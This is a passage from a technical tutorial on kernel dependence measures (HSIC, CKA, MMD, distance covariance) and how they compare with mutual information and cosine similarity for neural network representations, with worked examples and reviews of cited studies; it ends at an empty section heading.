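Here x and y are the two layers' activations on one random example, and x′ and y′ are their activations on another, drawn independently. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar the two examples are in the first layer, and l(y, y′) measures how similar they are in the second. We write k̄(x) for the average of k(x, x′) over all x′, and l̄(y) for the average of l(y, y′) over all y′.

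The first term is large when pairs of examples that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The other two terms correct for examples that are similar to all the others. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) builds this correction into the kernels by centring them, and writes HSIC as the average product of the two centred kernels.

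*Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2017) uses the name HSIC for the norm itself rather than its square, a difference in definition that affects published values.

### The estimator

With n examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n - 1)².

K is the Gram matrix of the first layer, with kernel k, and L is that of the second, with kernel l. H is the centring matrix I - (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying K by H on both sides gives the centred Gram matrix HKH. Centring twice has the same effect as centring once (HH = H), so

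tr(KHLH) = Σᵢⱼ (HKH)ᵢⱼ (HLH)ᵢⱼ.

Once the Gram matrices exist, a kernel with infinitely many features costs no more than a linear one.

Gretton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the population value at a rate of 1/√n. Some papers divide by n² instead of (n - 1)², which makes little difference when n is large. Both versions tend to be too high in small samples.

### A worked example: y = x²

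Let x be -1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². Then E[x] = 0 and E[xy] = E[x³] = 0, so the covariance of x and y is 0. Linear HSIC is therefore 0, although x determines y completely.

Now use the kernel exp(-(difference)²) for both variables. This is a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1/√2. It equals 1 for identical values, 0.368 for values that differ by 1, and 0.018 for values that differ by 2. Two independent draws give nine equally likely ordered pairs, of three kinds:

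| Values of x in the pair | Ordered pairs | k(x, x′) | l(y, y′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value twice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and either -1 or 1 | 4 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| -1 and 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 1 |

The population formula needs three averages:

- E[k l] = (3 + 4 × 0.368² + 2 × 0.018) / 9 = 0.3976.
- E[k] = 0.5009 and E[l] = 0.7191, with a product of 0.3602.
- k̄ is 0.4621 at x = ±1 and 0.5786 at x = 0, while l̄ is 0.7893 and 0.5786 at the same points. The average of k̄ l̄ is therefore 0.3547.

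HSIC is 0.3976 + 0.3602 - 2 × 0.3547, or about 0.048.

The result is positive because the Gaussian kernel's feature space contains curved functions, including some shaped roughly like x², which has a covariance of 2/9 with y. The nonlinear kernel has to be on x. With a linear kernel on x, HSIC stays at 0 whatever kernel we use for y, because the average of x is 0 both when y = 0 and when y = 1. With the Gaussian kernel on x and a linear kernel on y, HSIC is 0.038.

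### Maximum mean discrepancy

The next table gives the joint distribution of x and y in the example, beside the one that independence would produce:

| | x = -1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 1, actual** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **y = 1, if independent** | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| **y = 0, actual** | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **y = 0, if independent** | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by mapping every point into a kernel's feature space, averaging the features under each distribution, and taking the distance between the two averages. HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of x and y and the product of their marginals, with k(x, x′) l(y, y′) as the kernel on pairs. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) derives the three-term formula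 above this way. With real activations, shuffling the rows of Y approximates the product of the marginals, because it breaks the pairing but leaves each layer's own activations unchanged.

MMD is also the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among functions in the feature space with length at most 1. With linear kernels on x and y, the feature space contains only multiples of xy, which average 0 under both distributions. The function x²y averages 2/3 under the actual distribution and 4/9 under the independent one, but it is not in this space.

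### When zero means independent

A kernel is characteristic if different probability distributions always have different average features. Szabó and Sriperumbudur list the Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels as common examples. If k and l are both characteristic, HSIC(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are independent.

One direction is immediate. If X and Y are independent, the two distributions are the same and HSIC is 0 with any kernel.

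For the other direction, Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, adapts an argument by Lyons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If HSIC is 0, then f(x) and g(y) have zero covariance for every function f in the feature space of k and every function g in that of l.
2. Hold f fixed. Because l is characteristic, the functions g are rich enough to reveal any dependence of f(x) on y. So f(x) has zero covariance with every event of the form "y lies in B".
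3. Now hold B fixed and apply the same reasoning to k. The event "y lies in B" has zero covariance with every event "x lies in A".
4. The probability of both events is therefore the product of their separate probabilities, for all A and B. That is the definition of independence.

Steps 2 and 3 involve differences between distributions, which can be negative, so the proof needs slightly more than the definition of a characteristic kernel. Gretton meets this need by assuming kernels that depend only on x - x′, such as the Gaussian. Earlier proofs required the combined kernel on pairs to distinguish all distributions of pairs, which is harder to check. Szabó and Sriperumbudur show that for three or more variables, a characteristic kernel on each variable is no longer enough.

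Both kernels must be characteristic for the guarantee to hold. In Gretton's counterexample, points are spread evenly around a circle centred at the origin, and the kernel is characteristic on x but linear on y. Each x allows only two values of y, so the variables are dependent. But those values are equally likely and have opposite signs, so y averages 0 at every x and HSIC is 0.

With linear kernels on both sides, the functions f and g are weighted sums of units. Linear HSIC is 0 exactly when no weighted sum of units in X correlates with any weighted sum of units in Y, so a value of 0 rules out only linear relations. It would imply independence if the activations were jointly normal, but there is no general reason to expect that of a neural network. So linear HSIC, which most comparisons of networks use, does not test for independence despite its name.

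### Distance covariance and the choice of scale

Statisticians had separately developed distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov proposed in 2007. It uses the same three-term formula with distances |x - x′| and |y - y′| in place of kernel values. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that squared distance covariance is exactly four times HSIC with the kernel

k(x, x′) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ - ‖x - x′‖)

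and its counterpart for y. In the x² example, squared distance covariance is 8/81, or 0.099, and HSIC with these kernels is 2/81, or 0.025.

Raising each length in this kernel to a power q between 0 and 2 gives a family of kernels. At q = 2 the kernel is the ordinary dot product, so HSIC becomes linear HSIC and the x² example scores 0. For any q below 2, the example's score is positive.

The independence theorem holds for every Gaussian bandwidth and every q below 2, but it applies to the whole population. In a finite sample, the choice of kernel affects which kinds of dependence a test can detect. Sejdinovic and colleagues tested this on two artificial problems. In one, they rotated pairs of independent signals to make them dependent but uncorrelated, then added noise dimensions. With 128 examples of two-dimensional data, a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance between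 examples did better than q = 1, and q = 1/3 did better than both.

In the other problem, the density of (x, y) was proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy), so raising ℓ made the ripples finer. q = 1 beat the Gaussian kernel, and smaller powers did better still. The median distance reflected the overall spread of the data, but the dependence was at a much finer scale.

### How mutual information differs

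Mutual information compares the same two distributions as HSIC, but through the ratio of their probabilities:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Mutual information is also zero exactly when the variables are independent. In the x² example, it is 0.918 bits, which is all of the uncertainty in y, because x determines y.

Mutual information does not depend on distances between values. Multiplying x by 10, or relabelling its three values in any other one-to-one way, leaves the mutual information at 0.918 bits. In the ripple problem, mutual information is the same for every whole number ℓ, because increasing ℓ only repeats the same pattern more often. But HSIC with a fixed Gaussian bandwidth shrinks towards 0 as ℓ grows, because examples within one bandwidth of each other come to span many ripples.

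HSIC is much easier to compute from activations than mutual information. Mutual information generally requires estimating the probability density, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions, while HSIC requires only kernel values between pairs of samples. *ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for using HSIC to decide how many bits each weight matrix of a robot-control model should keep.

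HSIC is not an estimate of mutual information, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Duda, Bracha and Przybysz (2025), in *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test*, make the same point about information-bottleneck training, which controls how many bits a network's layers share. Practical versions of this method replaced mutual information with HSIC.

Their own alternative is closer to HSIC than they suggest. It rescales each variable to be uniform between 0 and 1, computes a set of polynomials of each, averages the product of every pair across the two sets, and sums the squares of those averages. Apart from sampling error, this is HSIC with a kernel built from those polynomials. It relates to mutual information only when dependence is weak, and even then it is about twice as large (in natural-log units), because the derivation replaces ln(1 + t) with t, dropping the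 next term, -t²/2.

### Two layers that read the same input

Kornblith and colleagues argue that mutual information is not useful for comparing representations. If two layers are deterministic functions of the same input, the mutual information between them can't exceed the mutual information between either layer and the input. By this measure, no other layer could be more similar to a given layer than the input is. In a fully invertible network, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, equal to the entropy of the input.

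Ordinary networks come close to this extreme. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. For a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer equals the entropy of the dataset for almost any choice of weights. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is 12 bits both before and after training. For continuous inputs it is infinite, and *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves a similar result.

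Earlier studies nevertheless reported that this quantity changed during training, but they had first rounded the activations into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the values computed from these bins measured how tightly inputs of the same class clustered together. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes the same point.

The same reasoning applies to two layers. If each layer gives every input a different vector, then a vector from one layer identifies the input and therefore determines the other layer's vector. The mutual information between the layers is then 12 bits for this dataset, even if they belong to two untrained networks.

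Part of this objection also applies to HSIC with a characteristic kernel. Two functions of the same input are nearly always dependent, except in special cases, such as when one layer is constant or the two layers depend on separate, statistically independent parts of the input. Given enough examples, a test of whether HSIC is zero would therefore reject independence for almost any two layers. Rejection would provide very little information about what the networks had learned.

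The size of HSIC can still be informative, because HSIC need not satisfy the inequality that Kornblith and colleagues use in their argument. Suppose the input is x from the worked example and two layers both compute x². The mutual information between the two layers is 0.918 bits, the same as between either layer and the input. HSIC with the Gaussian kernel is 0.079 between the two layers but 0.048 between either layer and the input.

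This advantage depends on the bandwidth. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical examples, and as the bandwidth shrinks, it approaches 0 for all others. If two layers each give every input a different vector, both Gram matrices then approach the identity matrix, and the estimate approaches 1/(n - 1) regardless of how the layers are related, which is the same failure as with mutual information.

Kornblith and colleagues have some evidence of this in trained networks. They used Gaussian CKA to match each layer with its counterpart in another network, across ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The accuracy was 99.3% with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance, 99.1% at 0.4 and 80.6% at 0.2. HSIC is useful here mainly because it treats nearby activations as similar, and much less because it can detect every kind of dependence.

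Even the size of the score partly reflects the inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 images, linear CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of the random networks, but only 0.95 between the trained classifier and a fine-tuned copy. Images with similar pixels tend to stay similar after one layer, whatever its weights.

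Their correction computes a Gram matrix for the raw inputs, subtracts the multiple of it that best fits each layer's Gram matrix, and compares what remains. This changed the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, they checked whether classifiers trained on two different image datasets were more similar to each other than random networks were. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28% of the trained pairs as more similar, depending on how they made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%.

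The two random layers arrange those images in nearly the same pattern, so 0.99 is a fair measure of how similar the arrangements are. Cui and colleagues call this uncorrected similarity spurious, but it is misleading only when used as evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. An untrained network is a useful baseline for testing that.

### No sign, no fixed limit, no fixed scale

HSIC is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative and doesn't indicate the direction of a relationship. Replacing y = x² with y = -x² leaves HSIC at 0.048. Flipping the sign of every activation in a layer changes its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to -1, but HSIC stays the same.

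HSIC also has no fixed upper limit that means "identical". Linear HSIC can grow without bound, while Gaussian HSIC stays below 1 but has a maximum that depends on the data and the bandwidth. In the worked example, the HSIC of y with itself is only 0.079, so the value of 0.048 between x and y does not mean that they are 5% similar.

Finally, HSIC changes with the scale of the activations. The next table multiplies x and y = x² from the worked example by the same factor and keeps the kernel fixed:

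| Factor | Linear HSIC of x with itself | Gaussian HSIC of x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 7.11 | 0.142 |

Setting the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance, as Kornblith and colleagues do, removes this effect for the Gaussian kernel. The linear kernel has no bandwidth, so it has no similar fix.

HSIC values are hard to compare or combine when their scales differ. Akbari and colleagues score each weight matrix by the HSIC between its output and a robot's correct actions, minus the HSIC between its output and the model's input states. They give each term its own coefficient because the two can differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the data and the kernel bandwidth.

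In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, linear HSIC identified the right layer only 22.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. The likely reason is that a layer with large activations has large covariances with every other layer, so it can score highest without being the best match. CKA corrects for this by dividing HSIC(X, Y) by its upper limit, √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)).

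## CKA: normalised HSIC as a cosine between Gram matrices

In terms of the two Gram matrices, CKA is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

The estimate of HSIC is the sum of the products of matching entries in the centred Gram matrices, divided by (n - 1)². In CKA that division cancels. If g is the list of all n² entries of HKH, and h is the same list for HLH, then

CKA(K, L) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖).

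This is the formula for cosine similarity. *SOTAlign* (2026), which aligns vision models with language models, lists this identity among the classical results on CKA. Both measures are therefore cosines, but the sample-wise cosine compares two lists of activations for one example, while CKA compares two lists of similarities between examples.

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Unlike an ordinary cosine, it cannot be negative, because HSIC is a sum of squares. It equals 1 when one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. If each layer has a single unit, linear CKA is the square of the correlation between the two units, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25. For x and x² from the previous section, linear CKA is 0, and normalising the Gaussian HSIC of 0.048 gives a CKA of 0.46.

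With linear kernels and centred activations, the identity from the previous section gives a shortcut:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

Linear CKA can be computed from matrices of inner products between units, without forming the Gram matrices between tokens. For 75,000 tokens, a Gram matrix has 5.6 billion entries, while the matrix of products between two layers of 4,096 units each has 17 million.

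### A quarter turn

Take four examples in a layer with two units, and rotate them all by 90 degrees to get a second layer:

| Example | X | Y | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (-1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (-1, 0) | (0, -1) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, -1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The sample-wise cosine is 0. Both layers have the same Gram matrix, which is already centred:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
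|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| **3** | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 |

Its squared entries sum to 8, so CKA is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

The two measures disagree in the other direction on the shared-mean example, where the sample-wise cosine averaged 0.99 and linear CKA is 0. CKA removes the mean by centring. Without centring, the cosine would be 0.9999 even between Gram matrices, because the constant 10 adds 100 to every entry of both.

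The earliest version of the measure, which Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001, had this problem. It had no centring, so it reacts to shifts in the mean, as *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) points out. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh added centring in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), which used the measure to choose kernels for a learning task. To see the effect of centring, suppose half the examples belong to one class and half to another. One kernel gives 2 for a pair from the same class and 0 for a mixed pair, and the other gives 1 and -1. Both kernels separate the examples into the same classes, but their alignment is 0.71 without centring and 1 with it.

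### Distances between examples

We can also read linear CKA as a comparison of distances. Alvarez (2026) proves in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that multiplying the table of squared distances between examples by -½ and centring it gives exactly the centred linear Gram matrix. In the quarter-turn example, the squared distances from example 1 are 0, 2, 4 and 2. Multiplying by -½ gives 0, -1, -2 and -1, and centring gives 1, 0, -1 and 0, which is the first row of the Gram matrix above.

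Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method used in neuroscience, compares tables of distances. RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but Williams (2024) shows in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

CKA measures the angle between two centred Gram matrices, so it discards their overall size. Xiong and colleagues study the distance between them instead, which they call the Centered Kernel Distance (CKD):

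CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) - 2 HSIC(X, Y),

with each Gram matrix first divided by its layer's number of units. If two layers are identical and we double every activation in one of them, CKA stays at 1 but CKD rises above 0.

### The case for ignoring rotation and uniform scaling

Kornblith and colleagues arrived at CKA by first deciding which changes a measure should be invariant to.

Invariance to rotation and reflection includes invariance to reordering the units, whose numbering is arbitrary. Their further argument for this invariance is based on training. Suppose we insert a fixed rotation between one layer and the next. If the next layer's initial weights come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, such as independent Gaussians, then a rotated set of weights is exactly as likely as the original. Gradient descent therefore produces the same outcomes with the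 same probabilities. This argument is good for plain gradient descent but weaker for Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, because Adam adjusts its step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

They say less about uniform scaling, only that a similarity measure should be invariant to it. Linear CKA is invariant because multiplying X by c multiplies its Gram matrix by c², and the normalisation cancels this factor. Gaussian CKA is also invariant if the bandwidth is a fixed fraction of the median distance. *REEF* (2024), which uses CKA to fingerprint language models, gives both proofs.

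If a measure that is invariant to rotations and reflections also ignored the scale of each unit separately, it would be invariant to every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Their Theorem 1, described earlier, shows why that is too much. All sufficiently wide layers with linearly independent examples get the same score. To prove this, we add rows to X until it is a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same to Y to get Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the original rows give XA = Y.

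For example, let layer X place two examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let layer Y place them at (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The examples are well separated in X and almost coincide in Y, but a linear map turns one layer into the other, so the measure rates the two layers as identical.

The theorem requires n linearly independent rows, which a centred matrix never has because its rows sum to zero. It therefore doesn't strictly apply to the centred matrices that Kornblith and colleagues assume. But we can still apply it to n - 1 of the examples, and the result extends to the remaining example because its row is minus the sum of the others.

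The theorem doesn't rule out these measures when there are many more examples than units. In that case, the argument against them depends on whether the scale of different directions is meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues point to image-generation methods that successfully use distances between a network's activations to measure how similar two images look. Those distances depend mostly on high-variance directions.

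### How CKA weights shared directions

The main alternative in 2019 was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weighted sum of units in X and the weighted sum of units in Y that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It then averages the correlations or their squares. CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

A formula from Kornblith and colleagues shows how CKA differs. Let uᵢ be the scores of the examples on the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be that component's variance (up to a constant factor). Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

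linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) × √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

Removing the weights λᵢ and μⱼ from the sum in the numerator and dividing by the number of units in the smaller layer gives the mean squared correlation from CCA. CKA sums the same overlaps between components, but weights each by the product of the two components' variances.

Suppose both layers have two components, with variances 9 and 1, and share only one of them:

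| Shared component | Linear CKA | CCA, mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The one with variance 9 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| The one with variance 1 | 0.012 | 0.5 |

A component with nine times the variance of another counts 81 times as much, so a few directions can determine the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the last layer before the output of their image classifiers, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

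Noise can also lower CKA between representations that share the same signal. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses two representations that are identical except that one also contains random activity in many extra dimensions. If the noise is much stronger than the signal, CKA is at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and n is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, this limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains all of the original.

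### The layer-matching test

The layer-matching test, which the previous section used to compare HSIC with CKA, assumes that each layer should be most similar to its counterpart in a network with different starting weights. Kornblith and colleagues ran it on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes:

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
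| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA weighted by importance (PWCCA) | 11.1% |
| CCA on the main components only (SVCCA), mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Each network had nine layers apart from the output, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Ordinary CCA did no better than that, and its mean correlation did much worse. This is probably because the layers differ in size. CCA can fit a small layer closely from any large one, so large layers match small ones and vice versa, and few layers match their own counterparts.

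The experiment did not test cosine similarity, and it could not have used the sample-wise version because the layers have different numbers of units. The result is evidence that CKA beats CCA on these networks, but the case against using cosine between separately trained networks depends on the argument about axes.

An appendix to the same paper repeats the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, and there the gap closes. The table gives the accuracy for activations taken at four points in each of 12 sublayers, where guessing would score 8%:

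| Measure | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Neither of CCA's difficulties arose, because all layers in these networks have the same width and the 75,804 tokens far outnumbered the units. The 2019 result is therefore specific to convolutional networks with large layers of unequal size. However, only CKA showed that, after the scaling step, attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled feed-forward ones. This difference lay in the scale of individual units, which does not affect CCA.

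Later work tested similarity by how well one network can use another's activations. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) passed the activations from one layer of an image classifier through a linear map plus an offset, then fed the result into the remaining layers of a second classifier. When they trained the map on the task, the combined networks came close to the original accuracy at most layers. The worst case, after the first layer of one design, kept 80% of that accuracy.

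They also fitted maps directly to the activations, without using the task. In later layers, a rotation or reflection did as well as an unrestricted linear map, which supports the choice of invariances in CKA for those layers. But the CKA score did not reliably indicate how well a combined network performed.

CKA is still a standard choice. In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues described CKA and RSA as more established and popular than newer indices based on triplets and quadruplets of examples.

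### Linear or Gaussian kernel

Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. For large bandwidths there is a mathematical reason. When the distance d between two examples is small compared with σ,

exp(-d²/(2σ²)) ≈ 1 - d²/(2σ²).

Centring removes the 1 and turns the remaining table, -½d² divided by σ², into the linear Gram matrix divided by σ². The factor 1/σ² cancels in CKA. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof depends on centring, and Alvarez gives a two-example case in which the uncentred versions stay at 1 and 0.80 at every bandwidth.

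The relation between x and x² shows what this costs. The median distance is 1 for both variables, and linear CKA is 0:

| Bandwidth, in median distances | Gaussian CKA of x and x² |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.010 |

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at all three bandwidths, so the score is never exactly 0 for dependent variables. But at a bandwidth of 5, the score is too small to be useful.

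Alvarez bounds the difference between Gaussian and linear CKA using the eccentricity ρ, the largest distance between two examples divided by the median distance. If the bandwidth σ is also measured in median distances and is at least ρ/2, the difference is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². When σ is well above ρ, Gaussian CKA therefore gives almost the same value as linear CKA.

This theorem doesn't explain the results of Kornblith and colleagues, who used bandwidths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, because ρ can't be less than 1. The kernel values themselves are more informative:

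| Distance between two examples, in medians | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.458 | 0.823 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.044 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.044 |

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) describes a Gaussian kernel as replacing each distance with one that rises steadily and then levels off. At a bandwidth setting of 0.8, typical pairs are still on the rising part, so the kernel keeps most of the information in the original distances. At 0.2, a typical pair has a kernel value near zero, so only the closest neighbours matter. This fits the drop in layer-matching accuracy at 0.2 described earlier.

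Alvarez found a similar pattern when comparing hidden layers of small networks trained on 12 small datasets. In networks with two hidden layers, the average relative difference between Gaussian and linear CKA stayed below 10% at bandwidths of 1 or more. At bandwidths of 0.25 or less, it exceeded 20% for several classification datasets and 70% for one of them, a set of DNA sequences. For most regression datasets, the difference was small at every bandwidth.

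Outliers widen the range in which the kernels can differ. In one dataset of 2,001 examples, eight outliers lay so far from the rest that ρ reached 25. The enormous activations of first tokens in language models would probably have the same effect. "Gaussian CKA" is therefore an incomplete description of a method without the bandwidth.

### When the coordinates mean something

The argument for ignoring rotation assumes that the two layers have no common axes. Del and Fishel (2022) argue in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* that this assumption fails when researchers use CKA to compare languages within one multilingual model, because unit 7 is the same unit for English and French.

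In cross-lingual transfer, a model might learn a task from English examples and then perform it in French. Its final classifier has one weight per unit, fitted to English activations. If the French activations were a rotated copy of the English ones, CKA would be 1 but the classifier would fail. CKA does not measure the unit-by-unit alignment that the transfer depends on.

Del and Fishel compared three versions of a multilingual model that differ only in where they normalise activations. Each was trained from scratch on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. After fine-tuning on English alone, all three reached 72% accuracy in French and 70 to 72% in Bulgarian on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Del and Fishel also computed CKA between the models' representations of sentences and of their translations before fine-tuning. It was fairly high in all layers of two versions.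 In the third, Normformer, it fell to around zero from layer 6 to layer 12, and a second training run gave the same result.

Those layers did match English sentences to their French translations more than half the time when Del and Fishel used cosine similarity to search 10,000 French sentences for the closest one.

This is strong evidence that CKA missed something, but it doesn't support the objection about rotation. Ignoring rotation can make a score too high, as in the rotated French example, but it can't make two similar representations look unrelated, since two identical layers have a CKA of 1 whatever else the measure ignores. SVCCA and PWCCA also ignore rotation, yet they gave scores of about 0.5 to 0.8 on the same layers. Del and Fishel suspect the variance weighting or the normalisation in CKA. A single unit with huge variance that behaves differently in each language could produce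 a score near zero even if all the other units behave the same in both.

Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), correlates each unit's activations on English sentences with its activations on the translations, then averages the absolute values. It shows clear similarity in the deeper Normformer layers. But ANC both keeps the coordinates fixed and gives every unit equal weight. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, though the SVCCA and PWCCA scores suggest that the weighting matters more.

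The absolute value also fits poorly with their own argument. They justify it by saying the next layer can reverse a sign with a negative weight. A classifier fitted to English can't reverse the sign for French alone, so a unit with a correlation of -1 would harm transfer while raising ANC.

The objection still holds in principle. Within one model, a high CKA between two languages doesn't show that a classifier will transfer between them. A measure that keeps the coordinates, such as ANC or centred cosine, addresses that question more directly. ANC does not work between separately trained networks, as Del and Fishel acknowledge.

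### One example at a time

CKA gives one number for a whole dataset. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, define a version for single examples, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). Row i of a Gram matrix lists the similarity of example i to every example in the dataset. With centred activations and linear kernels,

PNKA(i) = cosine between row i of K and row i of L.

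A high score means that the example has similar relations to the other examples in both layers. CKA is a weighted sum of these scores. The weight of example i is the product of the lengths of its rows in K and L, divided by ‖K‖‖L‖, so examples far from the average tend to count more. In practice, the unweighted average of the PNKA scores is very close to CKA. For pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, both were 0.925 with one architecture on CIFAR-10, and they were 0.668 and 0.658 with another on CIFAR-100.

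Scores for individual images vary widely around those averages. For the pair with an average of 0.925, about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The classifiers disagreed most often on low-scoring images and frequently misclassified them. Blurring or distorting an image lowered its score.

Kolling and colleagues also found each image's nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many appeared in both lists. Images with a higher PNKA had more neighbours in common, in all three designs and on both datasets. The cosine between an image's two activation vectors was not positively related to the number of shared neighbours.

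PNKA succeeds partly by construction, because an image's neighbours are the examples most similar to it, and PNKA compares those same similarities. Cosine's failure is expected from the argument about axes, since the networks were trained separately. Kolling and colleagues did not include a fairer test of cosine, which would first rotate one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

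## Orthogonal directions and independent features

CKA compares whole layers, but many studies of language models look at single directions, which are vectors in activation space that represent a concept such as "French text" or "a first name". A cosine near zero means that two directions are nearly orthogonal. It does not imply that the concepts are uncorrelated or statistically independent in the data, or that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

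### Two directions on the same data

The reading of an activation x along a direction u is the dot product u · x. The cosine between u and v depends only on the two vectors, but the covariance between their readings also depends on the data:

cov(u · x, v · x) = uᵀSv,

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. Dividing by √(uᵀSu × vᵀSv) gives the correlation. If all units have the same variance and none are correlated, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and the correlation equals the cosine. For any other S, the two disagree for some pairs of directions.

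Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8:

| u | v | Cosine | Correlation of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (-0.8, 1) | -0.62 | 0 |

The readings along the first pair are the values of the two units. In the second pair, the reading along v is unit 2 minus 0.8 times unit 1. This is the residual from linearly regressing unit 2 on unit 1, so it is uncorrelated with unit 1. Linear HSIC between two readings is their squared covariance, which is 0.64 for the first pair, which is orthogonal, and 0 for the second.

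Uncorrelated readings can still be dependent, as y = x² showed. For an example closer to language models, suppose half of all tokens are code and two directions are active only on code. On a code token, each reading is 1 or -1 with equal probability, regardless of the other. On any other token, both are 0. The covariance is 0 because positive and negative products cancel, but the readings are dependent because if one is nonzero, so is the other. Linear HSIC would be 0, while HSIC with Gaussian kernels would be positive.

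### Independence under intervention

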